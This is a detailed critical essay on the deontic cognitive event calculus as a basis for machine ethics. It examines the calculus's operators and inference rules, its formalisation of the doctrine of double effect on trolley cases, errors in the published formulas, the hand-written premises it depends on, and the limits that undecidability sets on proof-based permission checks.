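# Criticisms of the deontic cognitive event calculus as a basis for machine ethics

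## What is the deontic cognitive event calculus, and what was it built to do?

The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) is a formal logic for reasoning about what agents perceive, know, believe, intend and ought to do as events unfold over time. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu lead its development at the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. It is used mainly in machine ethics, the study of how machines could make morally acceptable choices. To get a verdict on a case, a user writes formulas for the facts, the mental states of those involved and the duties in force. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then derives what follows from them.

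Bringsjord and his colleagues are logicists, meaning they hold that machine intelligence, including moral reasoning, should rest on explicit formal logic and proof. They held this view about robots some years before the calculus existed.

### The 2006 proposal

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) asked how people could know in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield will behave ethically. They proposed that people let a robot perform an action only if there is a proof, in a deontic logic that humans have chosen, that the action is permissible. Deontic logics formalise ethical codes, with symbols for notions such as obligation and prohibition. A proof is a chain of steps from premises to a conclusion, where every step follows a fixed rule. Logicians write Γ ⊢ φ when the formula φ can be proved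 from the set of premises Γ.

Human overseers first choose an ethical code, which may be utilitarian, Kantian, a mixture, or a list of professional rules for a particular hospital. Philosophers would normally state the code in English, and someone then translates it into formulas. The engineers add general truths about time and action (for instance, that if one moment is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, the first is later than the third) and local facts such as the building's floor plan. Every meaningful action the robot takes must be provable from all these premises to be at least permissible. The robot must also do whatever the code makes obligatory, subject to ties and conflicts. If the automated methods reach no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour while the overseers settle the question with an interactive reasoning tool.

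Bringsjord and colleagues gave several reasons for choosing logic. Ethicists already argue in declarative sentences and draw inferences from them, and logic has a long record of success in computer science. Their most important reason, given what the robots might do, was trust. Software can pass many tests and still fail on the next case, whereas a proof covers every case that its premises describe. That is a real advantage, but the guarantee holds only as far as the premises are true.

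Their worked example is set in a hospital in 2020. One robot looks after a patient on life support, and another looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very costly drug. The first robot could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and the second could delay the drug to save money. They wrote four candidate codes, ranked the four possible outcomes, and checked whether the best outcome (life support on, drug delivered) follows from each code. It follows from only one, and the proof also assumes that the robots meet all their most stringent obligations. This result is unsurprising, since the successful code consists of the duties that, when fulfilled, produce the best outcome. The example shows how to check a code mechanically, but whoever writes the code must still make the moral judgements.

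The 2006 paper acknowledged three difficulties with the method. First, humans who work alongside robots will sometimes violate their own obligations, and a robot needs to reason sensibly in the situation that results. Second, reasoning in expressive logics is slow, although the paper predicted that no application would need more than four million formulas as premises, and suggested that provers could handle that many. Third, the method cannot be applied where humans cannot formulate an ethical code, and the paper recommended against deploying robots in life-or-death situations of that kind.

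### From false beliefs to duties

The hospital example used a logic due to the philosopher John Horty rather than DCEC. Horty's logic had one operator for "the agent sees to it that P" and another for "the agent ought to see to it that P", but it could not express what an agent believes or knows. The group had implemented a logic of knowledge, but in a separate system from the one that handled duties. Bringsjord and colleagues also conceded that even the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being, needed a more expressive logic than the one in their example.

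Two years later, Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord introduced the cognitive event calculus in *Toward formalizing common-sense psychology* (2008), an analysis of the false-belief task. In the usual version of this psychological test, Sally puts an object in one place and leaves the room, and Anne moves it while she is away. A child who passes predicts that Sally will look in the old place. To derive that prediction, a logic has to represent where the object is separately from where Sally believes it is. The cognitive event calculus does this by adding operators for mental states to the event calculus, an existing set of axioms about how events change which facts hold over time. DCEC descends from the cognitive event calculus and adds duty, hence "deontic". The RAIR Lab lists a formal specification of DCEC dated 2013.

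The US military helped fund much of this work. Air Force Research Labs in Rome, New York, partly funded the 2006 paper. In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research gave a larger award to a team led by Matthias Scheutz at Tufts University, in which Bringsjord's group was responsible for the formal logic. Tucker (2014), writing for the news site Defense One, reported that the award was $7.5 million over five years, shared among researchers at five universities. The Navy's programme officer was Paul Bello, co-author of the 2006 proposal, according to RPI's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014).

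In the same announcement, Bringsjord argues for putting moral reasoning on board the robot because people cannot write a finite list of rules in advance that covers everything that might happen in war. His own system also works from a finite set of premises, so he is presumably objecting to a list of ready-made verdicts, one per situation. He seems to hope that a prover can derive a verdict for an unforeseen situation from general principles and the facts at hand.

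DCEC was meant to handle only some of a robot's decisions. The lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) reproduce an architecture planned in 2014, which has four layers. The first is a fast and shallow check that flags situations that seem ethically charged. The second looks for an analogous past decision. The robot turns to DCEC, which its designers describe as more powerful but slower, only if that search fails to produce a confident answer. The fourth layer is a version of DCEC with richer "if" statements, such as "if the robot had acted otherwise, the officer would have lived". DCEC's intended role is therefore relevant to complaints about its speed.

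### The language

DCEC extends first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "every" and "some" applied to objects and their properties. Every term has a type, such as agent, moment, event, action or fluent (a fact that can hold at one time and not at another). The calculus also adds modal operators, which turn a statement into one about an attitude or a duty.

In one scenario from RPI's announcement, a robot medic on its way to a field hospital meets a Marine with a fractured femur. The Marine may die of internal bleeding unless the robot applies traction, which is painful. Parts of this situation could be written in DCEC as follows, with t for the present moment and t′ for a later one.

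| Element | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Event-calculus fact | holds(bleeding(marine), t) | The Marine is bleeding at t. |
| P, perceives | P(robot, t, holds(bleeding(marine), t)) | At t the robot perceives that the Marine is bleeding. |
| K, knows | K(robot, t, holds(bleeding(marine), t)) | At t the robot knows that the Marine is bleeding. |
| B, believes | B(marine, t, happens(action(robot, traction), t′)) | At t the Marine believes that the robot will apply traction at t′. |
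| I, intends | I(robot, t, happens(action(robot, traction), t′)) | At t the robot intends to apply traction at t′. |
| O, ought | O(robot, t, holds(bleeding(marine), t), happens(action(robot, traction), t′)) | At t, given that the Marine is bleeding, the robot ought to apply traction at t′. |

Other event-calculus formulas link events to fluents. For example, initiates(action(robot, traction), pain(marine), t) means that applying traction at t starts the Marine's pain. The full language also has operators for desire, communication between agents and common knowledge (C). Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. Operators can nest, so one formula can express what the robot knows about the Marine's beliefs. Putting "not" in front of the action in the last slot of O turns the duty into a prohibition.

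O counts as a two-place operator because, apart from the agent and the time, it takes two statements: a condition and a duty. Standard deontic logic has a one-place "ought", and that simpler design runs into trouble of the kind Bringsjord and colleagues illustrated with a puzzle published by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in 1963. Suppose that:

1. Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation.
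2. It ought to be that, if Jones operates, he tells the patient so beforehand.
3. If Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. Jones does not operate.

All four statements can plainly be true together, but standard deontic logic makes them contradictory. In that logic, an "ought" distributes over an "if", so statements 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, while statements 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. An axiom of the same logic rules out contradictory duties.

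With a two-place O, "if Jones operates" becomes the condition of one duty and "if Jones does not operate" the condition of another. None of the rules published with the calculus in 2017 chains the first duty to the second, so the argument does not reach a contradiction. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, state more generally that the two-place operator blocks the standard list of such contradictions.

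### Why plain first-order logic fails

A simpler plan would be to keep first-order logic and treat "knows" as one more predicate, like "is taller than". Provers for first-order logic are mature and fast, so there is a strong practical reason to want this. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject it with a short proof about a murder. An agent a knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. The owner is in fact Moe, but a does not know that Moe is the killer. Leaving out times, the premises and what follows from them are:

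1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))), a premise.
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)), a premise, where ¬ means "not".
3. Moe = owner(knife), a premise.
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)), from 1 and 3.
5. A contradiction, from 2 and 4.

The problem arises at step 4. First-order logic lets anyone replace a name with another name for the same thing, which is harmless for most predicates. If the owner of the knife is tall and Moe is the owner, then Moe is tall. But a detective can know a fact about someone under one description and not under another. Logicians call a context extensional if such replacement always preserves truth and intensional if it does not. Knowledge, belief, intention and the like are intensional. The RAIR Lab points out that the same problem arises in the plain event calculus if a belief is represented as a fluent that events switch on and off, and reports that more elaborate first-order encodings all seem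 to fail too.

DCEC avoids the contradiction by forbidding replacement inside its modal operators. I think the example refutes the naive encoding but has limited implications beyond that.

Other modal logics, including those that explain knowledge in terms of possible situations, can also block step 4. The murder case is a reason to use an intensional logic, but choosing DCEC over the others needs further argument.

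### The rules of inference

An inference schema is a rule for deriving a formula of one form from formulas of another. DCEC uses the usual schemata of first-order logic and adds its own for the modal operators. The appendix to the 2017 paper by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord lists them, and arguments about whether the calculus suits real robots mostly concern a handful of them.

**Perception gives knowledge (R1).** The schema is C(t, P(a, t, φ) → K(a, t, φ)), where the arrow means "if … then". Under this schema, it is common knowledge that agents know whatever they perceive. Under a companion schema, R2, it is common knowledge that agents believe whatever they know.

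**Knowledge implies truth (R4).** One may infer φ from K(a, t, φ). Most philosophers accept that nobody can know a falsehood. But under R1, a robot that perceives φ also knows φ, so the two rules together imply that whatever a robot perceives is true. The calculus therefore does not allow for mistaken perceptions, and an engineer who enters a faulty sensor reading under P asserts that the reading is correct.

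The schema R_B closes belief under proof. From B(a, t₁, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ and t₁ ≤ t₂, one may infer B(a, t₂, φ). Here Γ is a set of formulas that the agent believes, although elsewhere in the paper it denotes the background set of all premises supplied to the prover. Under R_B, the agent believes everything that can be proved from its existing beliefs, however long the proof, and holds those beliefs at all later times. The list contains no schema for giving up a belief. A parallel schema, R_K, does the same for knowledge.

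This is much stronger than the 2014 version. Slides by Bringsjord and Giancola show that the earlier version had separate schemata that let an agent combine two beliefs or take one inferential step from them, all at the same moment. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that normal humans do not believe everything their beliefs entail, but defend the idealisation as a closer fit for deliberate agents such as organisations.

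**A believed and real obligation becomes an intention (R14).** This schema allows one to infer K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)) from B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)) and O(a, t, φ, χ). That is, if an agent believes that φ holds, believes that it ought to bring about χ given φ, and really has that conditional duty, then it knows that it intends χ. By R4 it follows that the agent does intend χ. The duty must be real but the condition need only be believed, so a robot that wrongly believes the Marine is bleeding would still acquire the intention to treat him.

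Under another schema, R13, an agent that intends an action perceives that it happens. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, note that this leaves out agents who fail to carry out their intentions. Because perception implies truth, R13 and R14 together entail that an agent will act on a genuine duty if it recognises the duty and believes that the duty's condition holds. This is an attractive goal for a designer of ethical robots, but the schemata assume the property and don't guarantee that a physical machine will have it.

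These schemata matter more than they would in a conventional logic because the calculus's designers hold that the rules for using a modal operator also fix its meaning. They reject the more common possible-worlds account, a choice that other logicians dispute.

### What the group has modelled, and the objections

Members of the group have used DCEC and closely related calculi to model the false-belief task, weakness of will and the doctrine of double effect. In weakness of will, an agent gives in to a desire against its own judgement of what it ought to do. The doctrine of double effect can permit a harmful act if the harm is neither intended nor a means to the good effect, and the good effect sufficiently outweighs the harm. The group tested its model of the doctrine on two trolley problems. Govindarajulu and colleagues also sketched an account of virtue in which a machine identifies people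 worth admiring and learns their traits, though they called it embryonic.

One objection to basing machine ethics on this calculus is that people must write out the premises for each case by hand. The search for a proof may be slow, and for some questions it may never end. People also dispute what the formulas mean. False or contradictory premises can undermine every conclusion, a serious problem for a robot that relies on sensors and hearsay. Few people outside the founding group have used the calculus, so most of the evidence in its favour comes from its builders. Most AI systems now learn their behaviour from data, which raises the question of what a logic of this kind would still be used for.

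## How much must people write by hand before it can judge a case?

The 2017 double-effect paper by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord takes two moral cases from premises to verdicts and reports how many premises each one needed. It also shows which moral judgements people have to make before the prover starts.

### The conditions

The paper defines when an action complies with the doctrine of double effect. An agent a performs an action α at time t in a situation σ, and Γ contains the background premises. The definition covers effects up to a time H, the horizon. A utility function μ assigns a number to each fluent at each moment, positive for good effects and negative for bad ones. The set α_I contains the fluents that the action starts, and α_T contains those it ends. The action complies if it meets all the conditions below, whose formulas are copied from the paper. In the formulas, f_g is a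 good fluent, f_b is a bad one, and y is a moment after t and no later than H.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The action is not forbidden. | Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) |
| F2 | The net utility exceeds a positive threshold γ. | Γ ⊢ Σ_{y=t+1…H} ( Σ_{f∈α_I} μ(f, y) − Σ_{f∈α_T} μ(f, y) ) > γ |
| F3a | The agent intends at least one good effect. | Γ ⊢ ∃f_g∈α_I I(a, t, holds(f_g, y)) ∨ ∃f_b∈α_T I(a, t, ¬holds(f_b, y)) |
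| F3b | The agent intends no bad effect. | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, holds(f_b, y)) for f_b in α_I, and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬holds(f_g, y)) for f_g in α_T |
| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one. | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(holds(f_b, t₁), holds(f_g, t₂)), with three variants for fluents that do not hold |

The symbol ⊬ means "does not prove", so F1 and F3b hold only if no proof of a certain kind exists, and showing that is harder than finding a proof. The symbol ▷ is a new modal operator for "is a means to".

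The verbal version of the doctrine has a fifth condition, F5. If the action has bad effects, the agent must wish that the situation were different and that it did not have to act this way. Formalising that wish requires reasoning about what would happen in other circumstances, which is computationally hard. The 2017 formalisation therefore leaves out F5, so the verdicts below rest on F1 to F4.

### Two trolley cases

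Two people, P1 and P2, stand at positions 4 and 5 on track 1 and cannot escape an approaching trolley. In the switch case, the agent can divert the trolley at position 3 onto track 2, where it will kill a third person, P3. In the push case, there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3, which stops the trolley and kills P3.

The switch case has 39 premises and the push case has 38. Some are general. One gives the position of any trolley on any track after any interval, and others state what stays the same when nothing interferes. The program can use these to work out, for example, that an undisturbed trolley will be at position 23 at time 23.

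Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5. Each action causes one death and averts two. If an averted death counts as a bad fluent that the action ends, the expression inside F2's brackets is −1 − (−2) = 1 for each moment, so both actions pass F2.

The agent's goal also comes from a premise that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote into Γ, which says that the agent ought to save both P1 and P2. The agent believes that it has this duty and knows that it is in the trolley situation, so schema R14 turns the duty into an intention to save them, which satisfies F3a. Nothing in the premises implies that the agent intends P3's death, so both actions also pass F3b. They differ only on F4, which the switch passes and the push fails.

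| Matter | What people supplied | What the programs derived |
|---|---|---|
| Physical setting | The tracks, everyone's position, the effect of the switch, how trolleys move | Where the trolley goes and who dies, with and without the action |
| Values | −1 for each death, the threshold, the horizon | The net utility |
| Duty | The agent ought to save P1 and P2, and believes so | The agent intends to save them |
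| Options | One candidate action per case | Whether that action passes F1 to F4 |
| Doctrine | The conditions and the definition of "means" | P3's death is a means in the push case only |

Most of the moral content is in the middle column. The distinction between the two killings is the most interesting item in the right-hand column, because no premise labels one death a means and the other a side effect.

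Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that ideally the agent would derive its duty from more basic premises. They defend giving it the duty directly by pointing out that psychologists also tell their human subjects to save the people on the track. That defence is fair if the aim is to test the doctrine's conditions, but less persuasive if it is to show that a robot can work out what it ought to do. They say learning would be the obvious source of utilities, but they cite arguments that such learning can be very hard, and the paper assumes that a utility function already exists.

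The experiment is also small. The paper encodes two trolley problems, while the psychological study that inspired the experiment used 19. The two are the first of four that the study described in detail.

### The test for "means"

To find out whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the prover lists the entities named in the bad effect and deletes every premise that mentions any of them. If the remaining premises imply that the good effect would not have occurred, the bad effect was a means. Otherwise it was a side effect.

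In both trolley cases the bad effect is dead(P3), so the prover deletes every premise that mentions P3. In the push case, this also removes the push, so the trolley kills P1 and P2, which makes P3's death a means to saving them. In the switch case, the switch still diverts the trolley onto track 2, which is now empty, and P1 and P2 survive, so P3's death is a side effect.

The paper calls this test "far from perfect" and gives an example. Suppose someone breaks a window by throwing a stone at it. If the stone is deleted, the window stays whole, so the throw was a means to the breakage. If someone instead hits the window with a bat, the window is involved in both the hitting and the breaking, so the test deletes it along with the bat. The breakage no longer occurs, but only because there is no window left to break. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that the definition is no longer intuitive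 here, but say it still works.

The test gives the right answer in this example, but it can give the wrong one when the same person receives both the harm and the benefit, as in most medical treatment. For example, the robot medic's painful traction saves a Marine from bleeding to death. The pain is a side effect, since the traction would work just as well on an anaesthetised patient. Suppose the encoder records the benefit as a new fluent, stable(marine). The bad effect is pain(marine), so the test deletes every premise that mentions the Marine. A prover that treats fluents as false unless something makes them true, as the window example requires, will then derive that the Marine is not stable. The test therefore counts the pain as a means, and F4 forbids the treatment.

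If the encoder instead records the benefit as the end of bleeding(marine), the treatment fails F4 only if the remaining premises prove that the Marine goes on bleeding. Those premises no longer mention the Marine, so they cannot prove this. The pain therefore counts as a side effect, and the treatment passes F4. The two encodings describe the same benefit but produce opposite verdicts.

How an encoder groups facts into premises can also change the verdict. If someone writes the starting positions of P1, P2 and P3 as a single premise joined by "and", then in the push case, deleting what mentions P3 also deletes the positions of P1 and P2. The remaining premises cannot prove that the trolley kills them, so P3's death no longer counts as a means, and the calculus permits the push. Because the single premise is logically equivalent to three separate ones, an encoder would have little reason to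 suspect that choosing between them affects whether a robot may kill a bystander.

### Where the formulas and the words disagree

Two of the formulas printed in the 2017 paper do not match the explanations beside them.

One is F1. In DCEC, an action is forbidden if the agent has a duty not to do it: O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)). The printed condition puts another "not" in front of this duty, so an action passes if Γ does not prove that it is *not* forbidden. Throwing the switch therefore passes F1 if a consistent set of premises explicitly forbids it and fails if the premises state that it is not forbidden, which is the reverse of what the condition's wording requires.

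Removing either negation would fix the error, but the two corrections are not equivalent:

- Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) lets an action through unless the premises prove a ban. If they don't settle the matter, the robot may act.
- Γ ⊢ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) lets an action through only if the premises prove that there is no ban. If they don't settle the matter, the robot may not act.

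This difference could determine what a robot does in a situation that nobody foresaw. The group's 2006 proposal was stricter, because it required a proof that each action was permissible. The rest of the 2017 paper does not make clear which correction the group would choose. A later passage lists what a checker must be able to find out about a system, but under "Prohibitions" it gives the formula for the *absence* of a prohibition.

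The other mismatch is in the definition of ▷. The test needs the premises in Γ that do *not* mention the given entities, and the paper introduces an operation, ⊗, that selects them. But the printed definition subtracts this set from Γ, which leaves only the premises that do mention the entities. In the push case, the prover would keep the facts about P3 and discard the facts about the trolley, P1 and P2. It could not then prove that P1 and P2 die, so the push would pass F4. The paper reports that the push failed, so the program the group ran presumably follows the verbal description rather than the printed formula.

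These are probably slips in the write-up, and they do not show that the experiments went wrong. Both formulas appear in the same form in the PDF and web versions of the preprint. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2018), a follow-up by the same authors, repeats the conditions in words but does not reprint or correct either formula.

A smaller mismatch affects the trolley premise that states the duty to save P1 and P2. The grammar in the appendix of the 2017 paper allows only an action, or the absence of one, in the last slot of O. In this premise, the slot contains the statement that neither person is ever dead, so the premise is not a DCEC formula under the paper's own grammar.

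Two experts wrote the 2017 paper, and its acknowledgements mention five anonymous referees. If all of them missed such mistakes in a few lines of logic, people formalising a hospital's code of conduct should expect to make some too. A theorem prover will not catch these mistakes, because it checks what follows from the formulas, not whether they express what their writers meant. Testing the formulas on simple cases with known answers can help. For example, one case with an explicit ban would have exposed the error in F1.

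### Choices that decide the verdict

Even with a correct formalisation, the verdict depends heavily on the premises a person writes. If that person omits the duty to save P1 and P2, R14 no longer produces the intention to save them. Unless someone writes in the intention directly, F3a fails and throwing the switch becomes impermissible, although the same people live and die. Someone who believes that nobody may redirect a deadly threat towards a bystander could keep the duty to save P1 and P2 and add a ban on throwing the switch. F1, as worded, would then reject the action.

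Intentions can change the verdict too. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving systems that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Only the other complies with the doctrine. Since both systems behave the same way, whoever applies the test needs separate information about what each one intends.

Choosing the numbers in F2 also takes judgement. The formula adds up utilities over every moment until the horizon, while the threshold stays fixed. An action with a net benefit of 0.1 per moment fails a threshold of 0.5 if the horizon is four moments away and passes if it is six. An engineer might choose the horizon to make the computation easier and change moral verdicts without noticing.

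People must also choose which doctrine to formalise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* discusses a possible further condition, that the agent should try to minimise the harm and consider less harmful alternatives. F1 to F4 have no such condition, because they assess one action at a time. If the trolley could also go onto an empty third track, diverting it onto track 2 and killing P3 would still satisfy F1 to F4.

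The paper describes the missing F5 as a requirement that the action be unavoidable, but the later formalisation of F5 does not deal with this problem. In the 2018 follow-up, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalised it as two conditions. The agent must desire to be in a different situation, one that offers a permissible action with no bad effects, and must believe that in such a situation it would not perform the harmful action. These conditions capture the agent's reluctance, but neither requires that the present situation lack a harmless option, such as the third track.

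The addition also required people to write symbols for situations and for the actions available in them, an axiom connecting the two, and a premise about how agents behave outside dilemmas. The premise is that it is common knowledge that they will choose an action with only good effects.

A stricter or looser F4 would also produce different verdicts. In one trolley problem, throwing a switch uses harm to a person as a means to save others, yet the 2017 paper reports that most philosophers consider it permissible. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect to allow such actions, provided that the agent does not intend the harm. Someone has to choose between double and triple effect, because the choice cannot be settled by logic. Making that choice explicit is still an advantage, because other people can find the relevant formula and argue about it, but most of the people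 a robot might affect will not be able to read it.

### The objection beyond trolleys

The trolley encodings took about 40 premises for a scene with one vehicle, two tracks and three stationary people. The paper does not report how long the encodings took to write. A hospital ward or a battlefield would require far more premises, and someone would have to decide in advance which facts were morally relevant.

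Other systems share this problem. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, surveyed systems built by other groups and found that the case studies either used very simple methods to turn evidence into logical form or relied on an "oracle" to supply the information ready-made. For example, the case studies for an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons assumed accurate target identification and provided the relevant information in advance. The survey does not cover DCEC, but the trolley experiments fit the same description, because someone typed in P3's position for the prover to use.

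The amount of typing would matter less if the premises carried over to new cases. Bringsjord hopes that a robot will be able to derive verdicts in situations that nobody anticipated. F1 to F4 are general enough for this, since they do not mention trolleys, but most of the premises they operate on are specific to a case. Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describes a separate formalisation of double effect for a smart home that has to decide about an evacuation. It uses a simpler logic, but people still had to specify the available actions, the background facts, the possible consequences and the mechanisms that determine when each consequence occurs. Axioms about trolleys would not have helped with this. A prover can combine known facts in unexpected ways, but someone must first write down the relevant facts about things like smoke and stairs.

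The 2017 version of DCEC also cannot express the claim that an agent would comply with the doctrine in every situation. That claim would require a statement about all formulas that describe situations, and the language does not allow such statements.

### Early replies

One reply is that much of the work needs to be done only once. The event calculus already provides general axioms about time and change, and an axiom about how trolleys move works for any trolley. The 2018 follow-up reused both trolley encodings. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, describes a different system that also combines a version of the event calculus with the trolley problem and double effect, and that was similarly meant to provide a general and adaptable language.

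This reply has some force, since a library of axioms about vehicles or medicines could serve many robots, but little published evidence supports it. In the 2018 paper, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord applied their earlier encodings to the same two dilemmas. This shows that they could reuse a finished case, but not that its premises help with a new one. Values and duties are also likely to transfer less well than physics. For example, a premise that every death has a value of −1 might suit a trolley problem but be unacceptable in a hospice.

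Another reply is to make the formulas easier to write. The RAIR Lab lists a parser that converts controlled English, a restricted form of English with a fixed grammar, into DCEC formulas in real time. It also lists a parser for ordinary English, marked "coming soon", and a dataset that pairs English sentences with formulas, marked "in development". The controlled-English parser has no such note, but the whole list is described as "tools in development" and gives no accuracy figures for that parser.

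Such a parser would let a nurse or an officer write premises without learning logical notation, and language models now offer another way to translate ordinary sentences. But someone still has to decide that the agent has a duty to save P1 and P2, and how bad each death is. The earlier examples also suggest that a parser must get subtle distinctions right. "The Marine is stable" and "the Marine has stopped bleeding" are both natural ways to describe the benefit of traction, but the test for means gives different results for them.

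The most ambitious reply is to have the machine learn moral traits from people it admires. In the virtue-ethics paper by Govindarajulu and colleagues, one agent admires another's action if it believes that the action has positive total utility and starts no bad fluent. A further condition lets some agents feel admiration more easily than others. When the learner has admired someone often enough, it treats that person as an exemplar and looks for traits, which are types of action that the exemplar performs in a large share of the situations where alternatives were available.

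The learner then generalises from the situations in which it has seen the trait. It uses anti-unification, which replaces the parts that differ between two formulas with a variable. For example, hungry(jack) and hungry(jill) become hungry(x). In the paper's one worked example, an honest seller at a market says "broken" when an item is broken and "unbroken" when it is unbroken. From these two observations, the learner acquires the trait ⟨holds(x, t), happens(utter(x), t)⟩, which means "whenever x holds, say x".

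This idea is appealing because nobody has to write the rule about honesty. But the formula learned from the two examples does not restrict x to the condition of the goods, so read literally it requires the seller to announce any fact, including a customer's secrets. People would have to supply more examples or a narrower type for x.

The proposal also brings back the problem of utilities, since the learner needs them to decide whom to admire. Govindarajulu and colleagues list where these utility functions come from as an open question. Because admiration, as defined, requires an action with no bad effects, the learner could never admire someone for throwing the switch, or a medic for applying painful traction. The method therefore excludes the hard cases that the double-effect paper was written to handle.

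The proposal included no experiment, and it identified the lack of realistic examples and case studies as a bottleneck. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) later developed the approach and defended its ethical basis by arguing that exemplars are central to many traditions of virtue ethics. That argument makes the starting point less idiosyncratic, but people must still describe the exemplar's conduct in formulas.

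GenEth, a system described by Dennis and Fisher, had already gone further in learning from human judgements. It learns a principle for choosing between actions from ethicists' decisions about particular cases. Its developers connected it to a simulator for a small humanoid robot, which had to choose among six actions, such as recharging itself or reminding a patient to take medication. The ethicists did not have to write the principle, but the scenarios they judged were still made by hand. Someone also had to define and score the eight ethical features, such as minimising harm and respecting autonomy, that the robot's principle used to compare actions.

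## Does undecidability matter for a machine that must decide what is permitted?

The prover reached a verdict in the trolley cases and stopped. For some questions, though, a prover runs forever, and logicians have known since 1936 that better engineering cannot prevent this in every case.

### Why a missing proof is hard to detect

A program can search for a first-order proof of φ from Γ by generating every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each one is a correct proof. Checking is mechanical and every proof is finite, so the program eventually finds a proof if one exists. If none exists, it runs forever. Real provers search far more efficiently and can often establish that there is no proof. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can establish this in every case where no proof exists.

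Turing's argument uses computer programs. First-order formulas can describe how any program runs, and another formula can state that the program eventually stops. This last formula follows from the description exactly when the program stops. A method for detecting that a formula has no proof would therefore show whether a given program runs for ever. No such method can exist, because someone could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

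A type of question is undecidable if no program can give a correct yes or no in every case. Provability in first-order logic is undecidable but semi-decidable, meaning that a program can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no".

DCEC contains all the rules of first-order logic, so every first-order question is also a DCEC question. The modal schemata don't change the answers, because they add nothing to what follows from premises without modal operators. A program that settled every DCEC question would therefore settle every first-order one, which is impossible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge the problem at the end of their 2017 paper, as a source of future "efficiency issues". That description fits a search for a proof that exists, which only takes time. It understates the difficulty when a moral rule depends on there being no proof, because the search may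 never end.

Undecidability is a property of a whole class of questions, and many questions in an undecidable class are easy. The trolley cases are small enough for a program to settle by checking every possibility. The objection concerns a robot that must reason from whatever premises come up in its work.

### Proof of permission and absence of a ban

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that a robot should act only when it has a proof that the action is permitted. This rule suits a semi-decidable logic fairly well, because a robot whose search never ends doesn't act. But such a search never returns a failure, so somebody must choose a time limit after which the robot consults people. The 2006 proposal also requires robots to perform every obligatory action. This requirement suits such a logic less well, because a robot that doesn't prove a duty in time will neglect it.

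The 2006 proposal also included a way to show that no proof exists. The program looks for a counter-model, a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. This works well for the logic in the hospital example, which is decidable. In first-order logic, however, some unprovable formulas have only infinite counter-models, which a program that tries only finite situations will never find. The method is not available as it stands for the modal part of DCEC, because the calculus's designers reject reasoning with models.

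The 2017 conditions for double effect depend much more on the absence of proofs. The more permissive correction of F1 requires that there be no proof of a ban, F3b requires that there be no proof of a bad intention, and F4's deletion test can depend on the absence of a proof. No search can confirm in every case that a proof does not exist.

The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, still has to return a result. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) sketches ShadowProver's algorithm for a small fragment of DCEC with operators for belief, obligation and goals. The program replaces each modal formula with a plain symbol and calls a first-order prover. If that prover returns "fail", the program uses the modal schemata to add formulas to Γ and tries again. It reports failure when it has no new formulas to add.

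This sketch assumes a first-order prover that returns "fail" whenever no proof exists, and Church and Turing proved that no such prover is possible. The algorithm may also keep adding to Γ forever, because beliefs in this fragment persist to all later times and there is no last time. Govindarajulu and colleagues left for future work a proof that the algorithm is sound (finds only correct proofs) and complete (finds all of them). A working program has to stop some searches early, and "fail" then means only that it has found no proof so far.

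### A search that runs out of time

Suppose a nurse orders a painkiller for a patient at night, and a robot must decide whether to deliver it. The robot's premises include these:

1. A veto that binds someone's supervisor also binds that person: vetoed(supervisor(x)) → vetoed(x).
2. If a veto binds the nurse, the robot ought not to deliver the drug.
3. If no veto binds the nurse, the robot may deliver the drug.

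Nobody has entered a veto, and whoever wrote the premises forgot to say where the hierarchy ends. A prover that works backwards from the ban must show that a veto binds the nurse. It therefore looks for one that binds the nurse's supervisor, then the supervisor's supervisor, and so on without end. It can't prove permission either, because the premises don't settle whether a veto binds the nurse.

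A better prover would avoid this particular loop, and a model finder would quickly construct an example of a hospital without vetoes in which the premises hold and no ban applies. But any prover that can find every first-order proof will run forever on some other set of premises.

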